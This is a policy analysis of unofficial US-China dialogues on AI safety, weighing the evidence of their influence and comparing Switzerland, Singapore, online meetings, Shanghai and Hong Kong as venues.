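The best-known possible example of Track 2 influence is the 2024 statement by Biden and Xi on nuclear weapons. Brookings's *How will artificial intelligence impact security relations* lists agreements to emphasise human control over nuclear decisions among the dialogue's contributions. The timing is consistent with this, since the experts had been meeting for five years when the two leaders adopted the principle in Lima. Participants included former senior officials, who could easily have passed the idea on.

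But this account comes from the organisers, and they do not cite anyone who negotiated the Lima statement. The American government had also reached the same position by itself. In its 2022 nuclear policy review, it promised to keep a human involved in any decision to use nuclear weapons, and in May 2024 a State Department official publicly urged China and Russia to match that commitment. AI Safety in China credits the official Geneva talks instead. The private meetings may still have helped by showing the Americans that Beijing would accept such a sentence, but messages passed on informally leave no record to confirm this.

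The Geneva talks suggest that the dialogue's influence was limited. Brookings published *Laying the groundwork* in April 2024, a month before the two governments met. Yet Hass, in his interview with Edelman, called the official meeting "shambolic" because the delegations arrived with different expectations of the agenda and results. Nine rounds of unofficial talks had not given the governments a shared agenda. Hass's account is fairly convincing because he helps run the dialogue and would have liked it to do better.

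IDAIS has had more direct access, at least in China. Its scientists presented their statements to senior Chinese officials in Beijing and Shanghai, and the organisers reported that the officials in Beijing were enthusiastic. The organisers' accounts do not name any serving American official. Less than a month after the London meeting, Bessent said that he wanted to keep powerful models away from non-state actors, a concern the scientists shared. He and the scientists were probably responding to the same news, since Mythos had alarmed people in both countries that spring.

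Unofficial meetings have changed policy before. After the 1975 Asilomar conference on genetic engineering, the US National Institutes of Health adopted the scientists' safety recommendations. Asilomar is weak evidence about dialogue between rivals, however, because only 12 of its 139 participants came from countries that were not American allies. Pugwash is a closer parallel. Historians credit it with contributing to the 1963 treaty that banned most nuclear tests and the 1972 treaty on missile defences, though these came six and fifteen years after Pugwash began. The AI dialogues may have had a similar influence that nobody can yet document. So far, the evidence shows only that they have clarified terms and given officials ideas to consider.

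### Objections and replies

Sceptics in government ask what people without authority can achieve. Edelman, who has worked in government, accepts that Track 2 participants do not speak for it. He argues that this lets them explore ideas while governments keep "total deniability", and that officials have no time for "100-hour dialogues, 50-page studies" of every question. This is a good argument for using Track 2 to develop ideas, but someone still has to adopt them. Kyle Chan, Edelman's colleague at Brookings, said in October that an official dialogue mattered because it gave people in China a "green light from the top", China Daily reported. Chinese engineers and companies in particular are unlikely to share much without that approval.

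Another complaint is that the same few people attend. A writer for China-US Focus objected that most participants in Track 2 talks on AI came from foreign policy and the military, and few were technical experts or company representatives. This objection applies more to the Brookings-Tsinghua dialogue than to IDAIS, where most participants are scientists. But the two groups overlap. Fu Ying helped to found the Brookings-Tsinghua dialogue and signed three IDAIS statements. The Berggruen Institute funded the Brookings-Tsinghua dialogue and co-hosted the IDAIS meeting in Venice. It also publishes Noema, the magazine that carried both Fu and Allen's article and the Venice statement, *AI Safety Is A Global Public Good*. Saad Siddiqui, who led the study of promising topics, works for the Safe AI Forum, and his study recommends IDAIS as a place to discuss some of those topics.

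Unofficial dialogues probably need to stay small for participants to trust one another. The small size becomes a problem when regular participants mistake agreement among themselves for agreement between their countries.

Employers worry more about leaks. Guest and colleagues consider the added risk small, because researchers who want to share a technique can already publish it, and those who don't will be especially careful in front of a rival. Organisers can also forbid discussion of technical details about making models more capable and leave out people who work on that. These restrictions reassure employers but exclude some of the engineers who know the newest models best. Guest and colleagues are more worried that talk of AI's dangers will backfire. They have repeatedly seen people hear about catastrophic risks and then want their own side to build powerful AI faster.

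The charge that private talks give governments cover for doing nothing is harder to answer. Edelman says that "no one wants to have a conversation for its own sake", but this describes the participants' motives, not the governments'. The experts kept meeting throughout the two years when officials did not. Still, it is unlikely that the Trump administration would have restarted formal talks sooner if Brookings and Tsinghua had stopped theirs.

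Companies have more to gain from appearing to cooperate. In March 2024, the chief executive of Zhipu signed the Beijing statement, which called for a ban on systems that enable cyberattacks. In June 2026, his company released GLM-5.2, whose hacking ability CAISI rated close to that of a leading American model. No one is responsible for checking whether GLM-5.2 exceeds the limit set in the statement, and it has not been shown to do so.

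## What makes a meeting place neutral

The unofficial dialogues have met in Munich, Venice, Shanghai and London, among other places. Organisers often want a neutral venue, but a city can be neutral in some ways and not in others, so they need to check each separately.

### Six things to check

Organisers can check how easily participants could enter and leave a meeting place by considering the person likely to have the most difficulty attending, probably an engineer at a Chinese AI company. They can find out how long her visa would take and whether she could be sure of getting home. The host controls only part of this, since she may need Beijing's approval to travel regardless of where the meeting is held.

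A host has a stake if its government gains from a particular result. Most hosts also want the prestige of holding the meeting, but this does little harm if someone else chooses the chair, agenda and guests.

Local law determines how freely participants can speak and whether police or border officers may search their laptops. A lawyer can tell participants in advance what the law allows, but cannot guarantee that nobody will eavesdrop.

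Governments show whether they accept a meeting place by whom they send there. For unofficial talks, the equivalent sign is whether ministries and employers let their staff attend.

Local experts can serve as facilitators, interpreters who know machine learning, and testers whom neither side employs. Participants may also want to try out models during the meeting, but AI companies' regional rules sometimes prevent this. The last factor is travel, which takes working days as well as money for fares and hotels.

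### Accessible places and neutral places

Shanghai is accessible but not neutral. American experts fly there every summer for a conference that the Chinese government uses to promote its own ideas about AI. Switzerland's government has no side in the AI race, but the country can be hard for Chinese experts to reach. A Chinese engineer needs a Schengen visa, which usually takes about 15 days and can take 45. If her employer approves the trip only a week beforehand, she probably won't get the visa in time.

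Governments often negotiate in places that are not neutral. In 2025 Bessent and He Lifeng held their first five rounds of trade talks in Geneva, London, Stockholm, Madrid and Kuala Lumpur. Britain, Sweden and Spain are all military allies of the United States, but China still sent its vice premier. The negotiators brought their own agendas and needed little from their hosts beyond a secure building. A host's loyalties matter more when it also chairs the discussion or drafts the final statement, as hosts of expert meetings often do.

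### Switzerland

The European powers recognised Switzerland's permanent neutrality in 1815, and its diplomats have long carried messages between governments that do not speak to each other. They have represented American interests in Iran since 1980, for example. In August 1955, American and Chinese ambassadors began regular talks in Geneva, although the United States did not recognise the government in Beijing. Within six weeks they had agreed to let each other's civilians go home. That summer the United States also allowed Qian Xuesen to leave, a rocket scientist it had kept in the country for five years because of what he knew. He went on to lead China's missile programme, and officials in both countries might still remember this when a scientist asks to travel.

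China and the United States still accept Geneva as a meeting place, and their officials held the 2024 AI talks there. Russia stopped treating Switzerland as neutral after the Swiss adopted the European Union's sanctions over its 2022 invasion of Ukraine. China has less reason to object, since Switzerland did not join the EU's 2021 sanctions over Xinjiang.

Swiss neutrality has also provided cover for spying. For decades the CIA and West German intelligence secretly owned Crypto AG, a Swiss company that sold rigged encryption machines to more than 100 governments. China was never a customer, but a Chinese delegation that remembered the case would probably bring its own equipment to Geneva and would be wary of any testing software that a Swiss firm supplied.

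Switzerland has plenty of AI expertise. Its two federal technical universities released an open-weight model, Apertus, in 2025. Google, OpenAI and Anthropic have offices in Zurich, which is nearly three hours from Geneva by train. Hotels are expensive in both cities.

### The United Nations in Geneva

A meeting in Geneva may be more a United Nations event than a Swiss one, and Washington treats the UN and Switzerland differently. The UN held the first session of its Global Dialogue on AI Governance there on 6 and 7 July 2026. *A summer of AI summits reveals a widening US-China divide* (Tanner, Kerry and colleagues, 2026) describes it as the first international AI forum to include all 193 member states. The United States sent Katie Strickland, a senior adviser in the White House science office, who spoke about AI adoption, economic growth and liberty.

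That delegation was low-level, which fits the administration's stated policy. At the AI summit in Delhi that February, the White House science adviser Michael Kratsios rejected global governance of AI and urged countries to join an American export programme instead, New India Abroad reported. China has wanted the UN to be the main forum for years. Choosing the UN as the venue therefore favours China's position, even though the UN itself takes no side.

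The format doesn't suit a technical exchange either, because the session consisted mostly of plenaries on four broad themes. In the consultations beforehand, governments were the only group to put capacity-building (help for countries that lack computers and trained people) first, while most other groups put safety first. A UN scientific panel reported to the session that the United States has roughly 75% of the computing power in the world's 500 largest AI supercomputers, and China roughly 15%. The other 191 countries have good reason to want a say, but they can do little to help two laboratories compare their test results.

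Geneva was more useful for the other events held around the session. The AI for Good summit, which a UN agency convenes with the Swiss government, opened on 7 July and included a workshop on testing AI. The China Academy of Information and Communications Technology, a state research institute, launched an initiative there to pool tests and benchmarks. The Brookings and Tsinghua teams also held their public panel in the city that summer. Experts who are already in Geneva for a UN event can meet privately without having to explain a special trip.

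The Global Dialogue's next session is in New York in May 2027, and the UN has not yet authorised any later sessions. A 1947 agreement obliges the United States to admit people whom the UN invites, but American officials have sometimes delayed or refused their visas.

### Singapore

Singapore has never claimed Switzerland's kind of legal neutrality. American warships regularly use its naval base, China is its largest trading partner, and its government tries to stay on good terms with both. Max Tegmark, an MIT physicist who helped to organise Singapore's 2025 meeting on AI safety, said in a WIRED article reposted by wancore.fr that Singapore "gets along well with both East and West". He added that Singapore knows it will not build human-level AI, so it wants the countries that might build it to talk. Singapore has no obvious stake in which of them builds it first.

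Pax Silica, an American-led group that aims to secure supplies of chips and minerals for AI, gives Beijing a better reason to doubt Singapore's neutrality. Singapore was one of the group's seven founders in December 2025, according to The Next Web's *China’s AI alliance keeps growing, just as Washington tells countries to choose*. A Chinese official who approves trips abroad might also remember that Manus moved to Singapore before Meta bought it.

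Chinese organisations have continued to attend meetings there. In December 2024 the National University of Singapore, Tsinghua University and the Hong Kong University of Science and Technology convened a two-day forum on AI governance, with 53 panellists. *International AI Cooperation and Governance Forum*, by Koh, Norhashim and colleagues, lists Tang Jie, the chief scientist of Zhipu, on the safety panel, along with heads of research or policy from several institutes, including the technology chief of Britain's AI Safety Institute. Nobody on that panel came from the American government or an American laboratory, though IBM and Microsoft sent people to another panel. The forum was a good place to hear Chinese views on safety, but it offered little opportunity to hear American companies respond to them.

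The meeting of 26 April 2025 came closer to balance. More than 100 people from 11 countries attended, and *The Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (Song, Xue and colleagues, 2025) records what they agreed on. A committee of eight, two of them from Tsinghua, wrote a draft that all participants could comment on, then revised it several times. The final text sorts research into assessing risks, building trustworthy systems, and controlling systems after release. It also identifies work that competitors would gain from sharing, much as Boeing and Airbus share safety information.

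The drafters made agreement easier by leaving out policy and having everyone contribute as an individual. They also included a table of definitions, explaining that these applied only within the document. This let the scientists move on, though negotiators could not settle the meaning of *anquan* that way. The resulting document lists research topics but commits nobody to fund or carry out the work. *Strengthening global AI Safety*, an account by the Singaporean hosts, calls it a significant international milestone, which is too strong for a document without commitments.

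Singapore's AI safety meetings have drawn contributors from both the United States and China. The 2025 list includes staff from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and several Chinese research institutes, but nobody from a leading Chinese AI company. Singapore held a second meeting in May 2026, and *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (Bengio, Kankanhalli et al., 2026) lists contributors from Alibaba, Ant Group, ByteDance and Huawei as well as from the main American developers. Bloomberg reported Beijing's stricter travel approvals that same month, so the controls did not keep Chinese companies out of the work altogether. Some of these contributors may already have been based in Singapore or sent comments from home.

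The 2026 text goes further into subjects that worry both governments. It calls for shared reporting of serious cyber incidents involving AI and adds a companion report on managing the risks of AI agents. But Bengio and colleagues describe it as a scientific consensus rather than a policy document, and no American federal agency is among its listed contributors.

Singapore is easier to enter than Switzerland. Americans do not need a visa for a short visit, and since February 2024 Chinese citizens have not needed one for stays of up to 30 days. The trip is longer for Americans, with a flight of about 17 hours from San Francisco compared with about six from Beijing.

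Local testers could help run a joint exercise. Singapore's AI safety institute and its Korean counterpart used 12 realistic tasks to test whether AI agents leak private data. They found that an agent could finish a task correctly and still mishandle the data. American and Chinese teams could try to reproduce this sort of result.

Singapore restricts public speech more than Switzerland does, and it watches foreign influence closely. In 2017 it expelled Huang Jing, an American professor of US-China relations, saying he had worked for a foreign government that it declined to name. Huang denied the accusation. A closed workshop on testing methods is unlikely to cause trouble, but someone who lobbies Singaporean officials between sessions might. Foreign spies also recruit there. In 2020 a Singaporean, Dickson Yeo, admitted in a Washington court that he had used a fake consulting firm to gather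 information from Americans for Chinese intelligence.

### Taking turns

The two countries can also host each other. If the Miami meeting goes ahead in December, Trump and Xi will each have hosted twice in 2026.

Hosting a summit brings prestige. In AsiaOne's *As Trump basks in summit pomp, China's Xi strengthens his hand* (2026), analysts said that Trump had gained little from the year's three summits while Xi had improved his standing in the world. One of the three was in Washington, so hosting cannot fully explain the difference. Alternating hosts at least gives each side a share of the prestige.

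Alternating meetings between the two countries works much better for presidents than for engineers. A Chinese safety researcher may not get an American visa, while an American one may worry about exit bans or find that her university will not approve a trip to China. If different people dropped out each time, the two sides would have to rebuild trust at every meeting. An alternating dialogue therefore needs a core of people who can travel in both directions, and most of them are officials and senior scholars.

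### Meeting online

A video call removes the need for visas and flights. The Brookings and Tsinghua teams used one for their third round in 2020, after two in-person meetings had given them time to get to know each other.

Calls have to be short, because 5pm in San Francisco in winter is 9am the next day in Beijing. Participants can't see who else is in the room or whether someone is recording. Calls also have no coffee breaks, when an engineer might mention a failed test that she would leave out of her slides.

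In an online meeting, the platform's owner takes the place of a host. In December 2020 American prosecutors charged a China-based employee of Zoom, the American video company, with disrupting calls that people in the United States had organised to commemorate the Tiananmen Square killings, alleging that he had acted for the Chinese government. A call about AI safety is far less sensitive, but participants from both countries would remember that someone else controls the platform. Online meetings are best for routine follow-up, such as comparing results from a test that both teams have already agreed on.

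### Shanghai and its new organisation

China's main venue is the World AI Conference, held in Shanghai each July. Five ministries organised the 2026 conference with the city government, and Xi gave the opening speech. Chen, Hall and Baptista (2026) report in *Xi pitches China as leader of new global AI order* that he used the occasion to challenge American influence over the rules for AI. DigiChina's *Forum* described the conference as a crucial place for Beijing to promote its alternative.

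The day before the conference opened, 29 countries signed an agreement to create the World AI Cooperation Organization (WAICO), with its headquarters in Shanghai. The founders include Russia, Pakistan, Indonesia and Kazakhstan, according to Xinhua's *29 countries sign agreement on establishing World AI Cooperation Organization* (2026). The agreement calls the organisation independent, but Xi called it "a major move by China" in his speech, according to Xinhua's *Mankind creates first global intergovernmental AI cooperation organization* (2026). WAICO may eventually act more independently than that suggests, but an American official has little reason to assume so now. Participants at a Brookings discussion that Tanner and colleagues summarise noted that no Western country had joined, and thought the launch was more about appearances than commitments.

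George Chen of The Asia Group told PBS that WAICO could be seen as China's answer to Pax Silica. Washington seems to see a rivalry too. The Next Web reported that the State Department had drafted a letter warning partner countries not to join groups that duplicated its own, arguing that a country that joined every group would not really belong to any. The letter did not name China or WAICO, and the department had not sent it at the time of the report. Kazakhstan has joined both groups, so countries do not yet have to choose between them. If Washington made them choose, countries in the middle would find it harder to host meetings.

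Shanghai can still be useful for unofficial talks. In *Reporting Back from WAIC 2026* (Graylin, Triolo and colleagues, 2026), three contributors who travelled to the conference write about Chinese work on chips, open models and safety. Chinese engineers can attend without leaving the country, so the conference is one of the easiest places for a foreigner to meet them.

### The hosts compared

In the table, D marks a rating based on documented events or rules, and J marks a judgment. The ratings are for a small meeting of experts and officials without a UN agenda.

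| | Switzerland | Singapore | Taking turns | Online | Shanghai |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Entry and exit** | Fair (J) | Good (J) | Poor for engineers (J) | No travel (D) | Good for Chinese, fair for Americans (J) |
| **Host's stake** | Small (J) | Moderate (J) | Large but shared (J) | Depends on platform (J) | Large (D) |
| **Speech and devices** | Good (J) | Fair (J) | Uneven (J) | Weak (J) | Weak (J) |
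| **Governments' acceptance** | Good (D) | Good for experts (D) | Good (D) | Good for experts (D) | Poor in Washington (J) |
| **Experts and models** | Good (J) | Good (D) | Strong experts, unequal models (D) | Depends on location (J) | Few American models (D) |
| **Cost** | High (J) | High (J) | Moderate (J) | Low (J) | Moderate (J) |

Switzerland looks best for officials who want to negotiate discreetly, and Singapore for engineers who want to compare methods. The difference between them is small, and a helpful consulate could make the other place the better choice for a particular meeting.

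### What a venue cannot repair

A neutral host cannot change the laws that apply to participants abroad. American export controls apply to an American engineer in Geneva as they do in Boston, and a Chinese engineer may have to report on her conversations wherever she has them. Anthropic also bars the staff of Chinese companies from using Claude, whatever country they are in.

A pleasant setting also cannot settle a dispute over policy. Ng (2026), in *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger*, described the two presidents holding hands and briefly hugging while their disagreements over AI chips and export controls remained unchanged. The next day, analysts in CNA's *Warm embrace, fragile truce* (2026) named new American curbs on chips among the threats to the truce. Moving the talks to Geneva would not have removed the curbs or established what counts as an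 AI incident and who should answer the incident channel overnight.

The ambassadors who began talking in Geneva in 1955 moved to Warsaw in 1958, although Poland was a Soviet ally. They held 136 meetings in the two cities over 15 years but reached no formal agreement after the one on civilians, largely because they could not settle their dispute over Taiwan. The two governments negotiated their next major text, the Shanghai Communiqué of 1972, in China, once both leaders had decided they wanted better relations.

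## Hong Kong as a host

Hong Kong is part of China, but its laws differ from those in mainland cities such as Shanghai. When Britain returned the city in 1997, China promised to let it keep its own courts, currency and border controls for 50 years. Supporters think this makes Hong Kong a natural place for Chinese and American AI experts to talk. Critics say Beijing has since tightened its control over the things that would matter most to a nervous visitor.

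### The case for Hong Kong

Brian Wong, who teaches philosophy at the University of Hong Kong (HKU), has made the fullest public case for the city as a host. *Hong Kong Can Serve as a Critical Site for Sino-American AI Engagement* (Wong, 2024) argued that Hong Kong is part of China but has "a greater range of freedoms and maneuvering room". Wong would leave chips, military strategy and intelligence work off the agenda because he saw no prospect of agreement on them. He wanted small working groups on narrower subjects, such as keeping human commanders in charge of battlefield decisions. He also proposed that American AI companies open research offices in Hong Kong in return for access to customers in the Greater Bay Area, the group of southern Chinese cities around it. American developers have mostly moved away from such an arrangement since then, and Anthropic's latest policy explicitly excludes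 the city.

Supporters of Hong Kong as a host most often cite its common law. Foreign companies know how its courts treat contracts, and Wong suggests in the April 2026 essay *Hong Kong’s Cutting Edge in the World of AI Power* that the city could also mediate and arbitrate disputes over AI. The legal system would matter little at a two-day workshop, where no one expects a lawsuit, but it could help with a longer project, because a laboratory that lent a model to outside testers would want a confidentiality agreement that a court would enforce.

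Hong Kong's bilingual lawyers and academics could be useful to a workshop. The city passes its laws in Chinese and English, and both versions carry equal force, so drafters must choose between "safety" and "security" when they put *anquan* (安全) into English. They chose "safety" for the Occupational Safety and Health Ordinance (職業安全及健康條例) and "security" for the Safeguarding National Security Ordinance (維護國家安全條例). The universities teach mainly in English, and many of their staff also work in Mandarin. Few other cities have so many people who could interpret an argument about AI risk and then draft the result in both languages.

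Wong also points out that people in Hong Kong can use Google and X, which the mainland blocks. An American participant could read her email or look up a paper without special software. He concedes that OpenAI does not serve the city, though Google's Gemini is available.

Wong's last argument is that Hong Kong is close to Chinese technology companies. Shenzhen, where Tencent and Huawei have their headquarters, is about 20 minutes away by fast train. Wong also lists Hangzhou, where DeepSeek and Alibaba are based, as nearby, but it is roughly 1,000 kilometres away. An engineer from either company would have to fly for about two hours to reach Hong Kong, but could get to Shanghai by train in about an hour.

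### Who is making the case

Most of the people who promote Hong Kong for this role would benefit if it succeeded. Wong's university wants to host the meetings, and he moderated three sessions of its April conference. *HK well-placed to boost AI cooperation* (Li, 2026) reports that the city's leader, John Lee, opened a mainland-backed internet summit there that same month, at which officials and business leaders promoted the city for AI cooperation. *Hong Kong SAR to play key role in US-China relations* (Ip, 2025), an opinion piece in a state-owned newspaper, placed the city between two powers that were cautiously softening towards each other. These advocates tend to use the same few images, usually a bridge or a connector, but their agreement is weak evidence that the Americans want to meet in Hong Kong.

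Fewer outsiders have given an opinion. Wong cites Vuk Jeremić, a Serbian former president of the UN General Assembly, who thought Hong Kong could become a regional centre for UN bodies, though that is a different task from hosting two rivals. Jonathan Sumption, a British judge who resigned from Hong Kong's highest court in June 2024, wrote that the rule of law there was now seriously compromised on subjects the government felt strongly about. Other foreign judges stayed. Sumption's criticism does not rule out a fair hearing for an ordinary contract dispute, but Beijing feels strongly about AI.

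Outsiders also show what they think of Hong Kong as a host by attending events there. In May 2026 Georgetown University held a dialogue in Hong Kong with an HKU research centre for the second year running, and added closed sessions for scholars. According to the university's *Georgetown Initiative Convenes Students and Scholars for Second Annual Dialogue* (2026), the participants included Elizabeth Economy of Stanford's Hoover Institution, Taylor Fravel of MIT and Jennifer Staats of RAND, which does much of its research for the US government. They discussed the Beijing summit, including its technology agenda, with scholars from Fudan and other mainland universities. AI was at most a small part of the day, but people whose careers depend on good standing in Washington were willing to attend closed sessions in Hong Kong.

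### The forum of November 2025

On 17 November 2025, the China–United States Exchange Foundation held its sixth US-China Hong Kong Forum, co-organised with the Chinese People's Association for Friendship with Foreign Countries, a state-backed body in Beijing. Tung Chee-hwa, Hong Kong's first leader after the handover, set up the foundation in 2008. The American guests included Charlene Barshefsky, a former US Trade Representative; Max Baucus, a former ambassador to China; and the China scholar David Lampton, according to the foundation's *U.S.-China Hong Kong Forum 2025* (2026). The publication's captions name no serving American official and nobody from a leading American AI company. China's ambassador in Washington spoke by video, and John Lee addressed the welcome dinner.

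AI took up only part of the programme. The Star's *Why US should adopt ‘Chinese approach’ in AI* reports that Christopher Nixon Cox, a grandson of President Nixon, called bioweapons an "obvious area" for cooperation. Zhang Tuosheng of Tsinghua's security centre urged the governments to resume their talks and to include military AI. His colleague Sun Chenghao said on the sidelines that he found it hard to imagine Beijing cooperating closely on governance while Washington restricted China's access to hardware.

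Lee Kai-Fu, who runs the Chinese start-up 01.AI, told the audience that AI had not advanced through any "giant-step function" and that companies a few months behind would soon catch up. Bessent later used almost the same phrase to describe Mythos, but CAISI's tests supported Lee on the gap. Apparently no engineer from an American laboratory was on the stage to argue the point with him.

The forum led to no known joint statement on AI. The official talks that Zhang asked for resumed ten months later, but no evidence links them to his speech.

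Some Americans would hesitate to accept an invitation from these organisers. In January 2018 the University of Texas at Austin turned down money from the foundation, and in 2020 the State Department ended a forum for governors because it believed the friendship association was trying to influence American local officials. An AI dialogue with a different sponsor would avoid this problem.

### The conference and roundtable of April 2026

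HKU held a much larger event on AI on 10 and 11 April 2026. HKU's *Hong Kong Global AI Governance Conference 2026* reports 38 speakers and over 400 participants, but the university's press release counted registrations, and not everyone who registers for a free conference attends. Three of the 11 sessions were about education, and two were mainly about China, the United States and geopolitics.

Five of the 34 people named on the panels work at American universities, four of them at Harvard, including the legal scholars Cass Sunstein and Mark Wu. Xue Lan and Xiao Qian of Tsinghua, who both regularly take part in AI diplomacy, came from the mainland. The list includes no serving American officials and no one from OpenAI, Anthropic or Google.

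Chinese companies were better represented, but mostly by people who do not build the most advanced models. Alibaba's speaker, Fu Hongyu, directs AI governance at its research institute. Xu Li, the chief executive of the Hong Kong company SenseTime, spoke in the opening dialogue, and Lin Yonghua, chief engineer of the Beijing Academy of Artificial Intelligence, joined the panel on geopolitics. The US Commerce Department has put both SenseTime and the Academy on its Entity List. Harvard professors still appeared on the same programme, which suggests that lawyers' fears about such lists need not keep people away from a policy conference.

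The discussions stayed general. One panel warned that words such as "agent" and "trustworthiness" bring in assumptions from human psychology that may not fit AI systems. Another considered reporting requirements and procurement rules as ways to enforce international commitments. HKU published a summary of each session but no recommendations to either government.

The next day a smaller group met behind closed doors for the Victoria Harbour Roundtable, at a hotel beside Hong Kong's Ocean Park theme park. The Hong Kong Global AI Governance Hub, a research and meeting centre that HKU is still developing, described it as a Track 1.5 dialogue, which would mean that serving officials took part. But the hub hasn't published their names or said which governments they came from, so they may all have been Chinese or Hong Kong officials.

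The roundtable had three themes: Hong Kong's future as a centre for AI governance, AI safety and regulation across borders, and the role of universities in cooperation. Two of these concern the host and institutions like it, so safety might have received only a few hours of the day. The Hub calls the findings valuable but does not publish them, so outsiders cannot learn whether participants discussed mistrust, travel permission, translation or unequal access to models, or found ways around them.

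The organizers of a closed meeting have good reason to protect their guests, but they can do that and still publish a result. The National Committee on U.S.-China Relations' *U.S.-China Track II Dialogue on the Digital Economy Consensus Agreement* (2025) records what participants agreed at an off-the-record meeting in Beijing and lists the members of each delegation.

Beyond US-China talks, the Hub plans to train officials and company leaders from South, Southeast, West and Central Asia, advise on policy and educate the public. In his April essay, Wong likewise urged the city to serve what he calls the global majority. This work could give Hong Kong a useful role even if no American engineers came, but it may also distract the Hub from the harder task of US-China dialogue.

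### The forum of December 2026

On 2 December the Hong Kong University of Science and Technology held a forum on AI cooperation and governance with Tsinghua and the National University of Singapore. The same three universities had convened the 2024 forum in Singapore. The Hong Kong forum had two high-level dialogues and four specialised sessions. The dialogue speakers came from the mainland, Singapore, Britain and international organisations, according to Legal Daily's *“2026人工智能合作与治理国际论坛”在香港举行* (2026). The Chinese reports mention no Americans, although Trump and Xi had discussed AI across the border in Shenzhen less than two weeks earlier.

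Hong Kong's justice secretary, Paul Lam, told the forum that the city could become an important platform for global dialogue on AI. Harry Shum, a former Microsoft executive who chairs the host university's council, called Hong Kong an ideal place to build consensus. Xie (2026) reports for Xinhua, in *专家学者汇聚香港共商AI全球治理*, that Shum also said general principles had to become clear laws, responsibilities and working standards. The organisers released several "important research results" that Xie does not describe.

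Hong Kong's government has initially reviewed more than 600 existing laws and is considering changes to deal with AI, according to Jiemian's *港府：正考虑完善AI相关法律法规，已初步检视超600条现行法例* (2026). Any new rules on testing or liability would give foreign experts something specific to study there.

| Event | Americans named | Serving US officials | Staff of leading US AI companies | Published result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
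| **US-China Hong Kong Forum, November 2025** | Former officials, scholars | None named | None named | Speeches and press reports |
| **HKU conference, April 2026** | Mostly professors | None named | None named | Session summaries |
| **Victoria Harbour Roundtable, April 2026** | List not public | Unknown | Unknown | Themes only |
| **Georgetown dialogue, May 2026** | Scholars | None named | None named | Topics and participants |
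| **Three-university forum, December 2026** | None in Chinese reports | None named | None named | Unspecified research |

American AI scientists have come to Hong Kong in the past. Wong describes a 2023 symposium there in which Yann LeCun, who then led AI research at Meta, took part. The city still hosts technical meetings. Lingnan University held a workshop on tools for AI governance on 27 and 28 November 2026, with over 150 people registered, according to Asia Research News' *Four universities co-host International Workshop on Technologies for AI Governance* (2026). Its partners were universities in Guangzhou, Tokyo and Alberta, so two of the three were in countries allied with the United States.

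The organisers have not published their invitation lists. American companies may have refused to come, or nobody may have asked them.

### Entry from the mainland

Mainland residents need a special travel permit to visit Hong Kong, with an endorsement that matches the purpose of the trip. An engineer attending a workshop should therefore state that purpose. Older Chinese rules, which Refworld reproduces in translation, let officials refuse anyone who submits false documents.

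Paperwork for visiting Hong Kong has become easier for many professionals. China offers a "talent endorsement" that allows repeated visits of up to 30 days each, and it expanded the scheme to include the Yangtze River Delta from 5 November 2025, according to Morgan Lewis' *China Expands Cross-Border Policies to Boost Exchange of Talents and International Travel* (2025). An engineer in Hangzhou, which is in the delta, could in principle keep a valid endorsement and accept an invitation at short notice.

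The endorsement would not protect her from an exit ban. Article 89 of the National People's Congress' *Exit and Entry Administration Law of the People's Republic of China* (2012) defines "exit" to include leaving the mainland for Hong Kong, so a ministry that bars someone from travelling abroad also keeps her out of Hong Kong. If she takes the high-speed train, mainland officers check her documents in an area of the Kowloon station where mainland law applies, and they could turn her back there.

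It is harder to tell whether the unpublished approval requirement for selected AI staff also covers travel to Hong Kong. Bloomberg Law's *China Expands Travel Curbs to Top AI Talent at Private Firms* (2026) refers to "overseas travel", and *China restricts overseas travel for top AI talent at Alibaba and DeepSeek*, the Reuters version in The Standard, refers to trips "abroad". Chinese officials distinguish 出国, going to a foreign country, from 出境, crossing the mainland's border. Only 出境 includes travel to Hong Kong, and the English reports do not show which word the officials used.

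The requirement probably covers Hong Kong, since an engineer could use a trip there to leave the country for good or to pass on secrets. Beijing also treats travel to the city like travel abroad in other rules. Song and Guan advise public officials to check whether they need approval before private trips to Hong Kong, as they would before going abroad.

Officials may still approve a trip to Hong Kong more readily than one to London. Their reported fear that a foreign government might detain an expert hardly applies in Hong Kong, because the United States ended its extradition agreement with the city in 2020 and no foreign police force operates there. Officials could also expect the Hong Kong authorities to help if something went wrong.

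There is not enough public information to test this. Fu and Lin spoke in Hong Kong in April 2026, a month before Bloomberg reported the requirement, and they may not have been on the government's list.

### Entry for Americans

Americans can enter Hong Kong much more easily. According to the Hong Kong government, people from about 170 countries and regions can visit without a visa for seven to 180 days, and Americans can stay for 90. Americans generally need a visa for the mainland unless they are passing through. A company in San Francisco could therefore replace a sick employee the day before a workshop in Hong Kong, which would be difficult if the workshop were in Shanghai.

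Hong Kong turns some visitors away. In January 2020 its officers refused entry to Kenneth Roth, an American who then ran Human Rights Watch. In April 2025 Beijing announced sanctions over Hong Kong on American officials, members of Congress and heads of non-governmental organisations, but did not name them. A researcher at an organisation that criticises China might not know whether she would be admitted until she landed.

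Official American travel advice gives an employer no particular reason to prefer the city to the mainland.

### A Chinese city between China and America

Hong Kong cannot be neutral in the ordinary sense, because it is part of China, one of the two parties. Under the Basic Law, the city's constitution, the central government in Beijing handles its foreign affairs, so Hong Kong's leaders could not host official talks against Beijing's wishes or protest if Beijing used the talks for publicity.

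Beijing also has plans for the city. After the State Council published a white paper on global governance in June 2026, analysts suggested that Hong Kong could serve China's vision as a "convenor and superconnector" (Jiang 2026, *What is Hong Kong's role under China's new vision*). The day after John Lee opened the internet summit in April, mainland bodies held a forum on AI security there. The organisers included China's national computer emergency team, and the chief engineer of the country's internet regulator attended, according to China Daily. Because mainland bodies ran the forum, an American official on stage would have looked like a guest at a Chinese event.

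The best reply to the objection that Hong Kong belongs to China is that Americans already attend technology talks in Beijing, where the same objection applies more strongly. In August 2026, representatives of Chinese agencies and American participants, including the Asia Society, met there for a Track 1.5 dialogue that covered AI, according to MLex's *China-US Track 1.5 dialogue explores AI, trade cooperation* (2026). The digital economy dialogue has also met in Beijing.

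This reply makes Hong Kong acceptable to some Americans without making it neutral. An outside co-organiser can reduce the imbalance by sharing control of the agenda, the guest list and any final statement. Georgetown's involvement probably reassured American scholars more than any feature of the city did.

### When reachability matters more

Supporters can also argue that the most important requirement for a meeting place is that the right people can attend. A workshop in Geneva with perfectly neutral hosts is of little use if the Chinese engineer who ran the tests cannot come. For her, Hong Kong's main attraction may be that it is in China.

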